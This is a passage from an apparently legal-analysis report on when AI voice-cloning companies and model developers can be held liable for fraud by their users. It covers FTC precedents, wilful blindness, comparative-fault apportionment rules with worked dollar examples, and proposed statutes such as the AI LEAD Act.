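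A seller can also be liable for a product made for wrongdoing. The limit on this liability comes from the US Supreme Court's 1984 ruling on Sony's Betamax video recorder, which people could use to copy films illegally. Sony was not liable because many owners recorded programmes only to watch them later, which the Court considered lawful. If the recorder had had no lawful use, Sony would have been liable.

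### Supplying the means of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has an older theory that can require less proof of knowledge. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company can violate it by giving others the means to deceive. The theory goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a clothing maker sold shops garments falsely labelled as wool. The shops knew the labels were false, but the Supreme Court held that the maker had still done wrong by supplying them with a means of defrauding their customers.

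*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) is the closest precedent to the voice app. Neovi ran Qchex, a website where customers could create and send cheques drawn on a bank account they specified. Neovi did little to confirm that the account belonged to the customer, and fraudsters used the site to draw on strangers' accounts. Over about six years, customers whose accounts Neovi later froze for fraud created cheques worth more than $400 million, over half the value of all cheques drawn through the site. The Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling against Neovi without proof that it meant to help the fraudsters. The court treated Neovi's conduct as unfair in its own right, because Neovi had created and delivered the cheques itself and had reason to believe that many were unauthorised.

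Like Qchex, the voice app produced something in another person's name without checking that the customer had a right to it. But if only one cloned voice in 10,000 is used for fraud, as in the invented example of the consent check, the app's business looks far more legitimate than Qchex's.

#### The order against Rytr

The FTC tested the theory on generative AI in September 2024, when it announced a complaint against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service. Rytr offered more than 40 kinds of text, including emails, song lyrics and, until shortly before the case, customer reviews. Subscribers paying $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews. The complaint alleged that the tool invented specific details unrelated to what the customer had typed, and that some customers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled by agreeing to stop selling any service for writing reviews, and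 the commissioners approved the final order 3–2 in December 2024.

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024), one of two dissenters, objected that the complaint did not identify any published Rytr-generated review, let alone a false one that had misled a buyer. He argued that customers could use the tool to draft honest reviews, unlike the punch boards that the FTC used to pursue, which manufacturers made for shops to run illegal lotteries. If possible misuse were enough, he said, the makers of pencils, paper and printers would be breaking the law too. The other dissenter, Melissa Holyoak, stressed the lack of consumer harm and said that the majority had not properly weighed the service's benefits, according to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*.

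Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and on December 22, 2025 the agency set the order aside in a 2-0 vote. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan, which directed the FTC to review old orders and drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says that the facts in the complaint did not show a violation of Section 5, and that without a violation the order burdened innovation while protecting nobody.

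The dissenters were right that the complaint was weak, but they did not reject the theory. Ferguson accepted that a company supplying a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses can violate Section 5 if it "knows, or has reason to know" that the customer will use it to deceive, and the 2025 order repeats this. "Reason to know" is a lower standard than the one in *Smith & Wesson*. A complaint against a voice company could supply what the Rytr case lacked by identifying real victims and showing that the company had received their reports.

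The retiree could not sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce it. The agency also has less power to recover victims' money since 2021, when the Supreme Court removed one of its main ways of doing so. The FTC's theory is therefore more useful for changing a company's practices than for getting back her $200,000.

### Applying the rules to voice companies

On the facts so far, the company behind the voice app knew only that some customers were scammers, so a claim for aiding and abetting would almost certainly fail. Making the recording counts as knowing help only if somebody at the company knew what it was for, even though the app took a more active part than the social media companies in *Taamneh*, which only left accounts open. The missing consent check would count as a failure to act, which the retiree would have to pursue as negligence.

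The developer that licensed the model is even further from the fraud, much as the gun manufacturers were. If it had discovered that the app collected no proof of consent, it would have known that the app was breaking a licence term, but not that anyone was committing fraud. Kagan wrote that a manufacturer isn't an accomplice to every independent retailer "whom it fails to make follow the law".

The developer would face a greater risk of liability if it learned that the app's owner was deliberately serving scammers and kept collecting its fees. In *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its famous name to a company that used it to pass off other clocks as Waltham's. The clockmaker knew and did nothing, and an appeals court held it responsible for the deception. It was an FTC case, but a private plaintiff would use the same kind of facts to show knowing help.

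#### A company that leaves a known scammer's account open

Suppose another victim's bank had reported the caller to the voice company a month before the retiree's call. An employee read his scripts, concluded that he was running a bail scam, and recommended closing the account. A manager kept it open because the caller was paying for the most expensive plan. The retiree would then have a strong claim against the company under section 876(b).

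The company would have known far more than Cox did. Its records would connect a single account to the scripts, the cloned voices and the bank's report, so it could not argue that anyone in the house might be the wrongdoer. It also had a continuing relationship with him. Ochoa criticises the *Cox* majority for ignoring the difference between selling a video recorder, after which the maker has no further contact with the buyer, and providing a service, which the company can end when it learns what a customer is doing.

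The company's best defence would be that it had only failed to close an account, which the Court in *Taamneh* treated as passive. The retiree would answer that it made new recordings for a man it knew to be a thief, and her argument seems stronger. A court inclined to follow the *Cox* majority might still look for evidence that the company favoured him. A discount would help her, as it helped the prosecution in *Direct Sales*. The scam-advertisement suits allege that Meta charged probable fraudsters higher prices, which is also different treatment, though a surcharge is less obviously encouragement.

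An automated filter's estimate that the account had a 60% chance of being fraudulent would not prove that anyone knew of a fraud, since the customer might be writing a radio play. Only people the caller cheated after the company identified him could rely on its knowledge in a claim against it. If the company kept the account open for a few days because the police wanted to trace him, it would not be trying to help him succeed.

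A company usually learns of a political operation only after its tool has been used, as seems to have happened with ElevenLabs and the Biden recording, so it is hard to show that the company knowingly helped. If OpenAI had identified the Russian and Iranian operators and kept serving them instead of banning them, anyone the operators later defamed would have had a plausible claim against OpenAI.

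#### A company that sells a tool for impersonation

A seller is easiest to hold liable when it markets a tool for impersonating people without their knowledge. Criminals have advertised chatbots such as FraudGPT on underground forums as aids to fraud, and a victim who could find the seller would have little trouble proving intent. But the seller is likely to be as anonymous as the scammer, so it is more useful to ask when an ordinary business becomes liable for knowingly helping a deception.

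Almost no voice tool would fail the Betamax test. Audiobook publishers, video game studios and people who are losing their voices all have lawful reasons to clone a voice. A general voice model without any safeguards still has those uses, as does an open-weight model whose publisher has removed its refusals. A plaintiff would do better to look for promotion of unlawful use, as in *Grokster*. The evidence might be a slogan such as "they'll never know it isn't him", a ready-made script for posing as a relative in jail, or search ads shown to people looking for ways to fool a bank's voice check.

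The complaint the Consumer Federation drafted against Speechify falls short of this. Its tests suggest the safeguards are weak, but not that Speechify wanted scammers as customers.

### Companies that would rather not know

A company that never investigates its customers will never identify an operation, so a test based on knowledge seems to give it a reason not to look. The problem is worse than in negligence law, where a victim can argue that a careful company would have looked. Under section 876(b), a company does not know something merely because a careful company would have found it out.

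Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The leading case is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. A Hong Kong company had copied a rival's fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it was a copy. The Supreme Court held the company liable for encouraging others to infringe. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

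This would cover a voice company that stopped an employee's investigation just before she confirmed that a customer was a scammer. It would not cover a company that never hired anyone to investigate, because the Court said that recklessness and negligence are not enough. The second kind of company is probably more common, and only negligence law or a regulator can reach it.

Investigating is also less risky for a company than it can seem. A company that finds a scammer and closes his account has not knowingly helped him afterwards, so the investigation does not make it an accomplice. Under the test, a company is liable only if it finds a fraud and continues to serve the fraudster. An honest company therefore has some reason to investigate, though its lawyers may worry about keeping records of suspicions that nobody had time to resolve.

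Negligence law is supposed to cover companies that never check on their customers. In a state with the broad economic loss rule, though, a fraud victim may have no negligence claim, and the objection is then largely right. A company that avoids learning about its customers, but stops short of wilful blindness, might owe the victim nothing, while a more diligent competitor that found the scammer and was slow to act could owe her the full $200,000.

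Lawmakers could lower the standard. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule already forbids giving substantial help to certain deceptive telemarketers if the helper knows of the deception or "consciously avoids knowing" about it, though the rule concerns sales and charity appeals and may not cover a plea for bail money. Making "reason to know" the test for every private lawsuit would go much further and expose phone companies, banks and makers of word processors to claims over frauds they could have noticed. Ferguson used the example of pencils to warn against that result.

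In 1998, Congress protected internet providers from secondary liability for piracy if they adopted and reasonably carried out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Sotomayor's main complaint about *Cox* was that it made this protection pointless, since a provider that does nothing now faces almost no risk of liability either. Offering AI companies similar protection in exchange for monitoring their customers would have the same weakness wherever companies that don't monitor are already safe from liability.

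## Dividing fault by percentage and deciding who pays

If the retiree proves her case against the voice app, the developer or both, the jury decides how much she lost and gives each responsible party a percentage of the fault. The loss is easy to determine here because she sent $200,000. The judge then applies the state's rules to work out what each company owes. Those rules differ so much that, with the same percentages, she can recover $180,000 in one state, $60,000 in another and nothing in a third.

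### From percentages to money

For much of the twentieth century, most American states followed contributory negligence, under which a plaintiff who was even slightly careless recovered nothing. The California Court of Appeal's *Baird v. Jones* (1993) describes this as an all-or-nothing doctrine, which California's supreme court abandoned in 1975. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still apply the old rule to most negligence claims, so the retiree would recover nothing from a careless company there if a jury found her even 1% at fault.

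Almost every other jurisdiction uses comparative fault. Pure comparative fault reduces the award by the plaintiff's percentage of fault, however high, so someone who is 90% to blame for her own loss still collects 10% of it. Most states use modified comparative fault, which reduces the award in the same way but gives the plaintiff nothing once her share reaches 50% in some states, or exceeds 50% in others.

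Separate rules decide who bears the loss when a wrongdoer can't pay. Under joint and several liability, a defendant that has paid the whole award, minus the plaintiff's own share of fault, can sue the others for their shares, which is called contribution. But it bears the loss if they have vanished or gone bankrupt. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage, so the plaintiff bears that loss.

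Joint and several liability was the traditional rule, but many legislatures have cut it back since the 1980s. Florida replaced it with percentage shares in negligence cases in 2006, with limited exceptions, as the Florida Bar Journal's *Joint and Several Liability in Florida* explains. New Jersey still applies it, but only to a defendant with at least 60% of the fault. California still applies it to economic damages, such as medical bills or stolen money, but uses several liability for noneconomic damages, such as pain and distress.

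### What the retiree would collect

Suppose the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the caller, 20% to the voice app, 10% to the developer and 10% to the retiree for ignoring her bank's warning.

Under joint and several liability, her award is $180,000. She can collect all of it from the app, or all of it from the developer if the app has gone out of business. Nobody can collect the caller's $120,000, so the companies would normally divide it in proportion to their own shares, two to one. The app would then pay a total of $120,000 and the developer $60,000, three times what each would owe for its own fault.

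Under several liability, the app pays $40,000 and the developer pays $20,000. The retiree recovers that $60,000 and bears the other $140,000, which is 70% of the loss, although she was 10% at fault.

The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model statute that few states adopted, contains a compromise. If the retiree had sued the caller too and he could not pay, the judge would divide his $120,000 share among everyone else at fault. The app would owe another $60,000 and the developer another $30,000. The retiree would absorb the remaining $30,000 and collect $150,000 in total.

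Courts in some states reach the same figure by leaving the criminal off the verdict form, the sheet where jurors write each party's percentage of fault. The remaining shares must then add up to 100%. If the jurors keep the same proportions, the app is assigned 50%, the developer 25% and the retiree 25%, and she recovers $150,000.

That is much better for her than several liability with the caller on the form, but it also raises her own share from 10% to 25%. Leaving the caller off the form usually protects crime victims, but it could end her claim if the jury blames her more heavily. If the shares are 50% for the caller, 15% for the app, 5% for the developer and 30% for her, removing the caller raises her share to 30 out of 50, or 60%. She would still collect $80,000 under pure comparative fault, but she would get nothing in a state with modified comparative fault.

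| Rule | Shares 60, 20, 10 and 10 | Shares 50, 15, 5 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, caller on the form | $180,000 | $140,000 |
| Several liability, caller on the form | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Caller left off, pure comparative fault | $150,000 | $80,000 |
| Caller left off, modified comparative fault | $150,000 | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence | Nothing | Nothing |

Jurors don't rescale fault shares mechanically. They might well give an elderly fraud victim less than 60% when comparing her with only two companies. They would have more reason to do so in states where the judge tells them that a share over the cut-off ends her claim. Wisconsin courts compare the plaintiff separately with each defendant, so with 30% of the fault she would lose there to both the app and the developer, even with the caller on the verdict form.

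### How jurors set the shares

The American Law Institute published its *Torts* volume on apportioning liability in 2000, in response to the nearly universal adoption of comparative fault. Section 8 lists two kinds of factors for jurors to consider when setting percentages. The first is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether the person knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The section does not assign weights to these factors.

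In the retiree's case, the caller meant to steal, and his lie led directly to the payment. The app's owner knew the app asked for no proof of consent, and the app supplied the voice directly to the caller. The developer knew enough about the danger to write a rule, but was a step further from the fraud. The retiree risked only her own money, and she was under pressure from what sounded like her grandchild. Most jurors would probably rank the four in that order, from most to least at fault, but one reasonable jury could assign the app's owner 10% of the fault and another 40%.

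In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a social media addiction case and divided the fault between them. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, testified that she had started using YouTube at age six and Instagram at nine, and that addiction to them had worsened her mental health. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction*, report that the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Meta's share of the $3 million in compensation was therefore $2.1 million, and YouTube's was $900,000.

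The jury then added the same amounts in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff. Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* notes that jurors did not have to set punitive damages as percentages of a lump sum, so they could have chosen a different ratio.

The 70% is Meta's share of the fault divided between Meta and YouTube, so it doesn't mean that Meta caused 70% of the plaintiff's difficulties. The court's *Verdict Form* had a line for each of those two companies and required the two percentages to total 100%. It had no line for TikTok or Snap, which had settled before the trial, or for anyone in the plaintiff's family, although Meta had blamed her troubles on a turbulent home life.

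YouTube's smaller share may reflect evidence that she used it less as she grew older, but the jury gave no reasons. Both companies had appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta later settled the second Los Angeles case during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

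A Tesla case decided in 2025 is closer to a dispute between a developer and a user. A driver in Florida using Tesla's Autopilot system bent down to look for his phone and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. A federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, so Tesla owed roughly $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

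Neither verdict shows how a jury would divide fault between an AI company and a scammer, because Meta and YouTube were accused of much the same thing and the Tesla driver was careless rather than criminal.

### Comparing a careless company with a criminal

Prosser and Keeton's standard torts textbook described intentional wrongdoing as a different kind of fault from negligence, and some courts conclude that a jury can't sensibly compare the two. Other courts see only a difference in degree. The disagreement matters in fraud cases because a jury that weighs a thief's intent against a company's negligence will usually give the thief most of the blame.

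In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (California Court of Appeal, 1991), an armed man attacked Allen Weidenfeller in the parking lot of a San Diego bar that had inadequate lighting and security. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to Weidenfeller. It set his economic damages at $122,500 and his noneconomic damages at $250,000.

Under a measure that California voters approved in 1986, the bar owed only its own 20% of the noneconomic damages, or $50,000. It was jointly liable for the economic damages, so it owed $116,375, which was all of them except Weidenfeller's own 5%. That brought the total to $166,375. Weidenfeller argued that the measure did not apply when one wrongdoer had acted intentionally, which would have made the bar pay 95% of all damages, about $354,000. The court thought it absurd for a careless party to owe more because the other wrongdoer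 had acted intentionally, and reasoned that the more culpable party should bear the financial burden of its own act.

Because the attacker seldom pays, this reasoning leaves the victim to bear the loss. The court acknowledged that some victims would not recover in full, but said that anyone injured by a person without money has this problem. Its decision remains influential in California. According to Severson & Werson's *Nigel B. v. Burbank Unified School Dist* (2023), a later appeals court held that the judge must let jurors divide fault between a careless defendant and an intentional one if either asks.

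A California fraud victim would do better than Weidenfeller, because stolen money is an economic loss. The app would be jointly liable for the retiree's $180,000, though probably only for its own share of any damages for distress. A candidate defamed by a fake video might do worse than the fraud victim, since harm to reputation and feelings is largely noneconomic.

#### A jury that blamed the city more than the killer

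A criminal doesn't always receive most of the fault, as in the Arizona Supreme Court's *Hutcherson v. City of Phoenix* (1998). Chiquita Burt called the emergency number to say that her former boyfriend, who had threatened to kill her the night before, was on his way to the apartment where she was staying. The operator gave the call the lowest priority, which had an average response time of more than half an hour. Twenty-two minutes later, the former boyfriend shot Burt and her new boyfriend, Darryl Usher, and then himself.

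The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the city and 25% to the killer. Arizona uses several liability, so the city owed Burt's mother $450,000 of her $600,000 award (Arizona Court of Appeals, 1996). The appeals court ordered a new trial on the percentages because it did not think an operator could be three times as much at fault as a murderer.

The state's supreme court restored the verdict, adopting a dissenting judge's distinction between culpability and "responsibility for foresight and avoidance". The killer's culpability was enormous and the operator's was slight, but the operator had notice of the danger and a chance to prevent it, and jurors could give that as much weight as they liked.

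This is the retiree's best argument in a state with several liability. Her lawyer would tell the jury that the caller was always going to try to steal, and that it was the app owner's job to stop him. On the invented facts, a 75% share for the owner would still be surprising, since the owner didn't know about this caller the way the operator knew about the killer. It would be much less surprising if an earlier victim had reported him.

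#### Leaving the criminal off the form

In *Merrill Crossings Associates v. McDonald* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court approved leaving a gunman out of the division of fault. An unknown man had shot Lawrence McDonald in a Wal-Mart parking lot in Jacksonville. The trial judge kept the gunman off the verdict form, and the jury assigned 75% of the fault to Wal-Mart and 25% to the shopping centre's owner. Florida's comparative fault statute excluded any action "based upon an intentional tort", and the court held that McDonald's suit, although it alleged negligence, was in substance about an intentional shooting. The court also said it would be irrational to let a business reduce its liability because of the crime that its security should have prevented.

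The court relied on section 449 of the Restatement (Second), which addresses whether a defendant is liable, and extended its logic to how much the defendant pays.

Businesses objected that they could owe very large damages for a small share of the fault. Florida Trend described a case in which a drunken customer raped a 68-year-old woman in a Burger King bathroom. The jury assigned 20% of the fault to the restaurant and 80% to the rapist, and an appeals court made the restaurant's owner pay all of her damages.

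Florida's legislature later sided with property owners in a 2023 statute. *Premises liability for criminal acts of third parties* (2025) requires jurors to consider the fault of everyone who contributed when someone injured by a crime on commercial or other property sues. The statute covers only claims against those who own, lease, operate or manage the property. A fraud victim suing a voice company in Florida could therefore argue that *Merrill Crossings* still applies to her, as could the plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. If a suit over the shooting reaches a jury, whether the verdict form lists the gunman could affect the damages OpenAI owes more than almost anything else.

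#### Making the careless party answer for the criminal's share

Section 14 of the Restatement's apportionment volume offers another solution. The criminal stays on the verdict form, so the jury can divide fault among everyone it considers to blame. But a defendant that is liable for failing to protect the victim from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own.

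With shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10, the app would be liable for $160,000, which is its own $40,000 plus the caller's $120,000. The developer would be liable for $140,000, its own $20,000 plus the same $120,000. The retiree could still collect no more than $180,000 in total. Neither company is liable for the other's carelessness, as it would be under full joint liability. If the app went bankrupt, the developer would therefore owe $140,000 instead of $180,000. Section 14 also keeps the retiree's share at 10%, so it avoids the problem that leaving the caller off the form creates for a victim with a larger share.

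The section fits the app well because a consent check exists specifically to stop impersonation. It fits less well for the developer of a general chatbot, whose alleged carelessness might be poor testing or weak monitoring of all kinds of use.

The Indiana Supreme Court's *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013) is the clearest example of a court refusing to adopt section 14. An Indianapolis motel hired a maintenance man without asking about his criminal history. He left after two days, kept a working master key, and later robbed and killed a guest, James Santelli. The jury valued the claim at $2.07 million and assigned 97% of the fault to the killer, 2% to the motel's owner and 1% to Santelli. The owner therefore owed only 2% of the total, or $41,400.

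The trial judge thought the percentages were against the weight of the evidence and ordered a new trial on them, and the supreme court agreed. But it refused to make the owner pay the killer's share. Indiana's statute requires jurors to count intentional acts when they divide fault, and the court had already read it as abolishing joint liability. The court also thought it incongruous to make the owner pay that share when Indiana law gave the owner no right to recover the money from the killer. That is a fair reading of the statute, though a right to recover money from a prisoner serving 85 years, or from an unidentified scammer, is worth very little.

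Courts remain divided on whether a careless party can reduce its share of fault because of a crime it should have prevented. The Indiana court allows this and lists Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota as agreeing. It lists Kansas, Florida and Tennessee among the states that do not. The Arizona court expressly left the argument against such reductions undecided in *Hutcherson* because the plaintiffs had not raised it.

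Section 14 seems the best of these rules for voice fraud. Under several liability, a company pays less as the criminal's conduct gets worse, even though it has the most reason to prevent the worst crimes. The objection that a company with a small share of the fault can face a large bill is still serious, especially for a developer with 5% of the fault whose business customer has disappeared.

### Wrongdoers who are absent or immune

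In states that recognise non-party fault, jurors can assign a percentage of the fault to someone who is not in the lawsuit. Defence lawyers call this the empty chair, because nobody is in court to defend the person they are blaming. The tactic is well suited to an unidentified scammer. The defendant usually has to prove that the absent person was at fault, but the retiree has to prove the caller's fraud anyway, so her own case would supply that proof for the companies.

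Florida's supreme court held in *Nash v. Wells Fargo* (1996) that a defendant that wants a non-party on the verdict form must specifically identify them in its pleadings. A description such as "an unknown caller abroad" might not be enough, so a company could have to do some of the investigating that the police failed to do.

A defendant may also be able to blame someone the plaintiff could never sue. The Florida Legislature (2001) describes a car accident in which the court cut a passenger's noneconomic damages by 50% to reflect the fault of a driver who could not be joined in the suit. The retiree could face the same problem with her bank. The bank suspected a scam but still sent the money, so the companies would like jurors to shift ten percentage points of fault from the app to the bank. Under several liability, this would cut her award from $60,000 to $40,000, and she might have no negligence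 claim against the bank to recover the difference. She could reply that the bank owed her no duty in tort. Arizona, for example, defines fault as an "actionable breach of legal duty", so a party that breached no duty should not be assigned a percentage of fault.

#### Foreign governments

A foreign government that runs an influence operation is usually immune from suit in American courts. To sue one, a plaintiff has to fit her claim into one of the exceptions in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. One exception covers torts that cause injury in the United States, but it excludes claims for libel, slander, misrepresentation and deceit, which are the natural claims against people who spread lies. Courts have also generally applied it only when the whole tort took place in the United States.

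In *Democratic National Committee v. Russian Federation* (2019), for example, the party sued over the hacking and publication of its emails during the 2016 election. Judge John Koeltl described Russia as the primary wrongdoer but dismissed the claims against it because it was immune from the suit. He also dismissed the claims against the other defendants, partly because the First Amendment protects people who publish stolen material that they did not steal.

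An exception for commercial activity might cover a state agency that ran a phone fraud for money, though the agency would argue that theft isn't commerce. Private contractors don't automatically share a government's immunity, but they are often as hard to reach as the government. Even a plaintiff who wins a judgment against a foreign state may struggle to collect it, because the statute separately protects much of the state's property.

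Whether jurors can still assign the immune government a percentage of the fault depends on the state and the kind of immunity. In *Richards v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), an asbestos maker wanted to shift part of the blame to tobacco companies, which a California statute protected at the time. The California Supreme Court refused because it read the statute to mean that selling tobacco to people who knew the risks was not a tort. In 1992, however, it had let a defendant blame an employer who was immune only because injured workers must use the compensation system.

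Foreign immunity looks more like the employer's immunity, since it stops a court from hearing the case but does not make the government's conduct lawful. A developer could therefore probably ask a California jury to assign most of the fault for a defamatory fake video to a foreign intelligence agency. With several liability, the person defamed would then recover very little. In a state with joint and several liability, the developer would pay the government's share with no realistic prospect of contribution. A court that thought this unfair might instead find that the developer owed no duty.

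### When the victim was careless too

The retiree's carelessness doesn't reduce what the caller owes her. The court in *Weidenfeller* cited an earlier California ruling that a victim's negligence is no defence to a fraud claim, because someone who sets out to deceive shouldn't benefit from how easy it was.

She still has to show that she was justified in relying on the lie, but under section 540 of the Restatement (Second), the victim of a deliberate lie may rely on it even if she could have discovered the truth by investigating. Section 541 denies recovery only if she knew the statement was false or it was obviously false. A warning that a payment might be a scam doesn't make it obvious that a familiar voice is fake.

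Her carelessness does count in her claims against the app and the developer if they were merely negligent. The companies would stress that the bank gave her a specific warning about this payment, that the sum was very large and that one phone call to her grandchild would have exposed the lie. Her lawyer would answer that these scams depend on panic and secrecy, and that the voice persuaded her to distrust the bank.

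It could also be argued that she should bear no share of the fault. A consent check protects people who might believe a cloned voice, so reducing her award because she believed one would undo part of that protection. Many courts accept a similar argument when a hospital fails to watch a suicidal patient and then blames the patient for the injury. But a hospital has agreed to look after the patient, while the app's owner had no dealings with the retiree. A judge would probably let the jury decide, and a share of 10% seems more likely than zero.

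#### How knowing help changes the bill

If the retiree proves that the app knowingly helped the caller, these reductions largely disappear. People who commit an intentional wrong together are traditionally jointly liable for all of the harm, and the app could not use her carelessness as a defence any more than the caller could. The app would owe her the full $200,000, compared with $40,000 for negligence in a state with several liability.

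California is especially strict with intentional wrongdoers. *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) concerned a man who died after sheriff's deputies restrained him. The California Supreme Court held that a deputy who had committed an intentional tort could not use the 1986 measure to reduce his share of the noneconomic damages, even though others had been negligent.

The app also could not recover part of the damages from a developer that was only negligent. California's contribution statute denies contribution to anyone who intentionally injured the plaintiff, and in *Allen v. Sundean* (1982) the California Court of Appeal held that a builder who had fraudulently concealed unstable landfill could not recover part of his liability for the fraud from a negligent party. *Baird* lets one intentional wrongdoer seek a share of the damages from another, so the app could pursue the caller if he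 were found.

A plaintiff may not want to push this claim too hard, because liability insurance generally doesn't cover deliberate wrongs. If she proves that a small company knew about the fraud, she could win a larger judgment but have less money to collect it from.

### Blaming the user

OpenAI has already argued in court that a user's misuse of its product caused or contributed to the harm. *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI cited terms of use that required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing the safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

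A misuse defence can defeat the claim if the misuse was unforeseeable, either because the product was not defective or because the misuse was a superseding cause. If the misuse was foreseeable, the defence usually reduces the award through comparative fault. Arizona's definition of fault expressly includes misuse and modification of a product, and FindLaw's *Comparative Negligence in Arizona* reports that the state's supreme court applied comparative fault to the misuse defence in 1995. OpenAI would find it difficult to call the misuse in *Raine* unforeseeable, since it writes rules about minors and self-harm.

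The defence works differently when the user is a criminal and the victim is a stranger. The retiree misused nothing, so the company can't reduce her award on that ground. It can only argue that the caller's misuse increases his share of the fault, which helps the company under several liability but doesn't change what she can collect under joint liability. In a state that leaves the criminal off the verdict form, the argument may not reach the jury.

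### Contracts and settlements that move the loss

Terms of use bind only the people who agree to them. The app's terms may forbid impersonation and limit the company's liability to its customers, but they can't take away the retiree's claim, because she never saw them. The company could sue the caller for breaking the terms, but its judgment would be as hard to collect as hers.

The licence between the app and the developer matters much more, because both companies are within reach of the courts. Suppose the licence contains an indemnity, a promise by the app to repay the developer for any loss caused by the app's failure to collect proof of consent. The developer could then recover from the app the $60,000 it would have borne under joint liability, leaving the app to bear the whole $180,000. The retiree could still collect from the developer, so the indemnity would protect the developer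 only as long as the app could pay.

Another common clause limits what either company can recover from the other, often to a year's fees. If a year's fees were $12,000 and the retiree had collected all $180,000 from the app, the developer would argue that it owed the app $12,000 instead of $60,000. Whether the limit covers claims for contribution depends on the wording. Courts tend to interpret a clause narrowly if it excuses a party's own negligence, and they generally won't enforce one that excuses fraud.

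Settlements can also shift the loss between companies. Suppose the developer pays the retiree $10,000 before trial in a state with joint liability. Some states subtract the amount paid from the award, so the app would owe $170,000. Others subtract the developer's share of the fault, which is $20,000, so the app would owe $160,000 and the retiree would receive $10,000 less than the full award. In many states, a defendant that settles in good faith is protected from contribution claims. A developer with a small share of the blame therefore has a strong reason to settle early, before it becomes the only solvent company left in the case.

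## What proposed American statutes would change

The retiree could collect $180,000 in one state and nothing in another on the same facts and fault percentages. A statute could remove much of that variation. It could classify an AI model as a product, let fraud victims recover lost money from careless companies, or decide who pays the share of a criminal nobody can find. Between September 2025 and October 2026, members of Congress, the White House, California's legislature and an advocacy group all produced proposals on some of these points. Several would make developers liable for foreseeable misuse by strangers, while the White House proposed barring states from imposing that liability.

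California's law, AB 316, is the only one in force. The federal measures do not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026, and any bill still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their texts still matter because legislators often reuse language from old bills. For example, a 2026 Senate draft repeats most of the liability rules in a 2025 bill.

### The AI LEAD Act

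The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would classify AI systems as products. People harmed by them could sue in federal court, as could state attorneys general and the US Attorney General. The bill defines an AI system as software that uses machine learning and can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions. A voice-cloning model probably qualifies, though its maker could argue that turning text into speech is none of these things.

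A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate instructions or warnings, and breaking an express promise about the product. Even a careful developer would be liable if the product was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The victim would not need a contract with the developer.

The rule on foreseeable misuse would help the retiree most. She would still have to prove that the defect was a proximate cause of her loss, and the developer would again argue that the caller's crime caused it. But a court that had already found the misuse foreseeable enough to make the product defective would have trouble ruling that it was too unforeseeable for the developer to be liable.

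To claim careless design, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Her lawyer might propose a model that refuses to copy a voice until it receives a matching recording of the speaker's consent. At least one voice-cloning company already asks for a recorded statement, which would help her. The bill also treats a product as defective if it breaks a safety statute or regulation meant to reduce the risk in question. If an agency required proof of consent for voice cloning, a product that broke that rule would be defective.

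The biggest change for fraud victims is that the definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". The economic loss rule, which could now end the retiree's negligence claim before anyone looked at the evidence, would no longer block it.

The definition also includes "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". That might cover a voter who stayed home because a clone of the president's voice told her to, but not the three New Hampshire voters who sued, since they voted anyway. A candidate could claim reputational injury from a fake video, but the First Amendment would still apply. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that public figures who sue over a publication for emotional distress must prove a knowing or reckless falsehood, as they must in defamation suits. A campaign committee probably could not sue, because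 the bill gives the claim to individuals and government lawyers.

#### Who counts as a deployer

The bill defines "deployer" broadly to include anyone who uses or operates an AI system for their own purposes, as well as companies that offer one to others, so the retiree's caller is a deployer. Deployers are liable as if they were developers if they substantially modify the system or if they intentionally misuse it in a way that causes the harm. The caller clearly misused the voice model, but he has disappeared.

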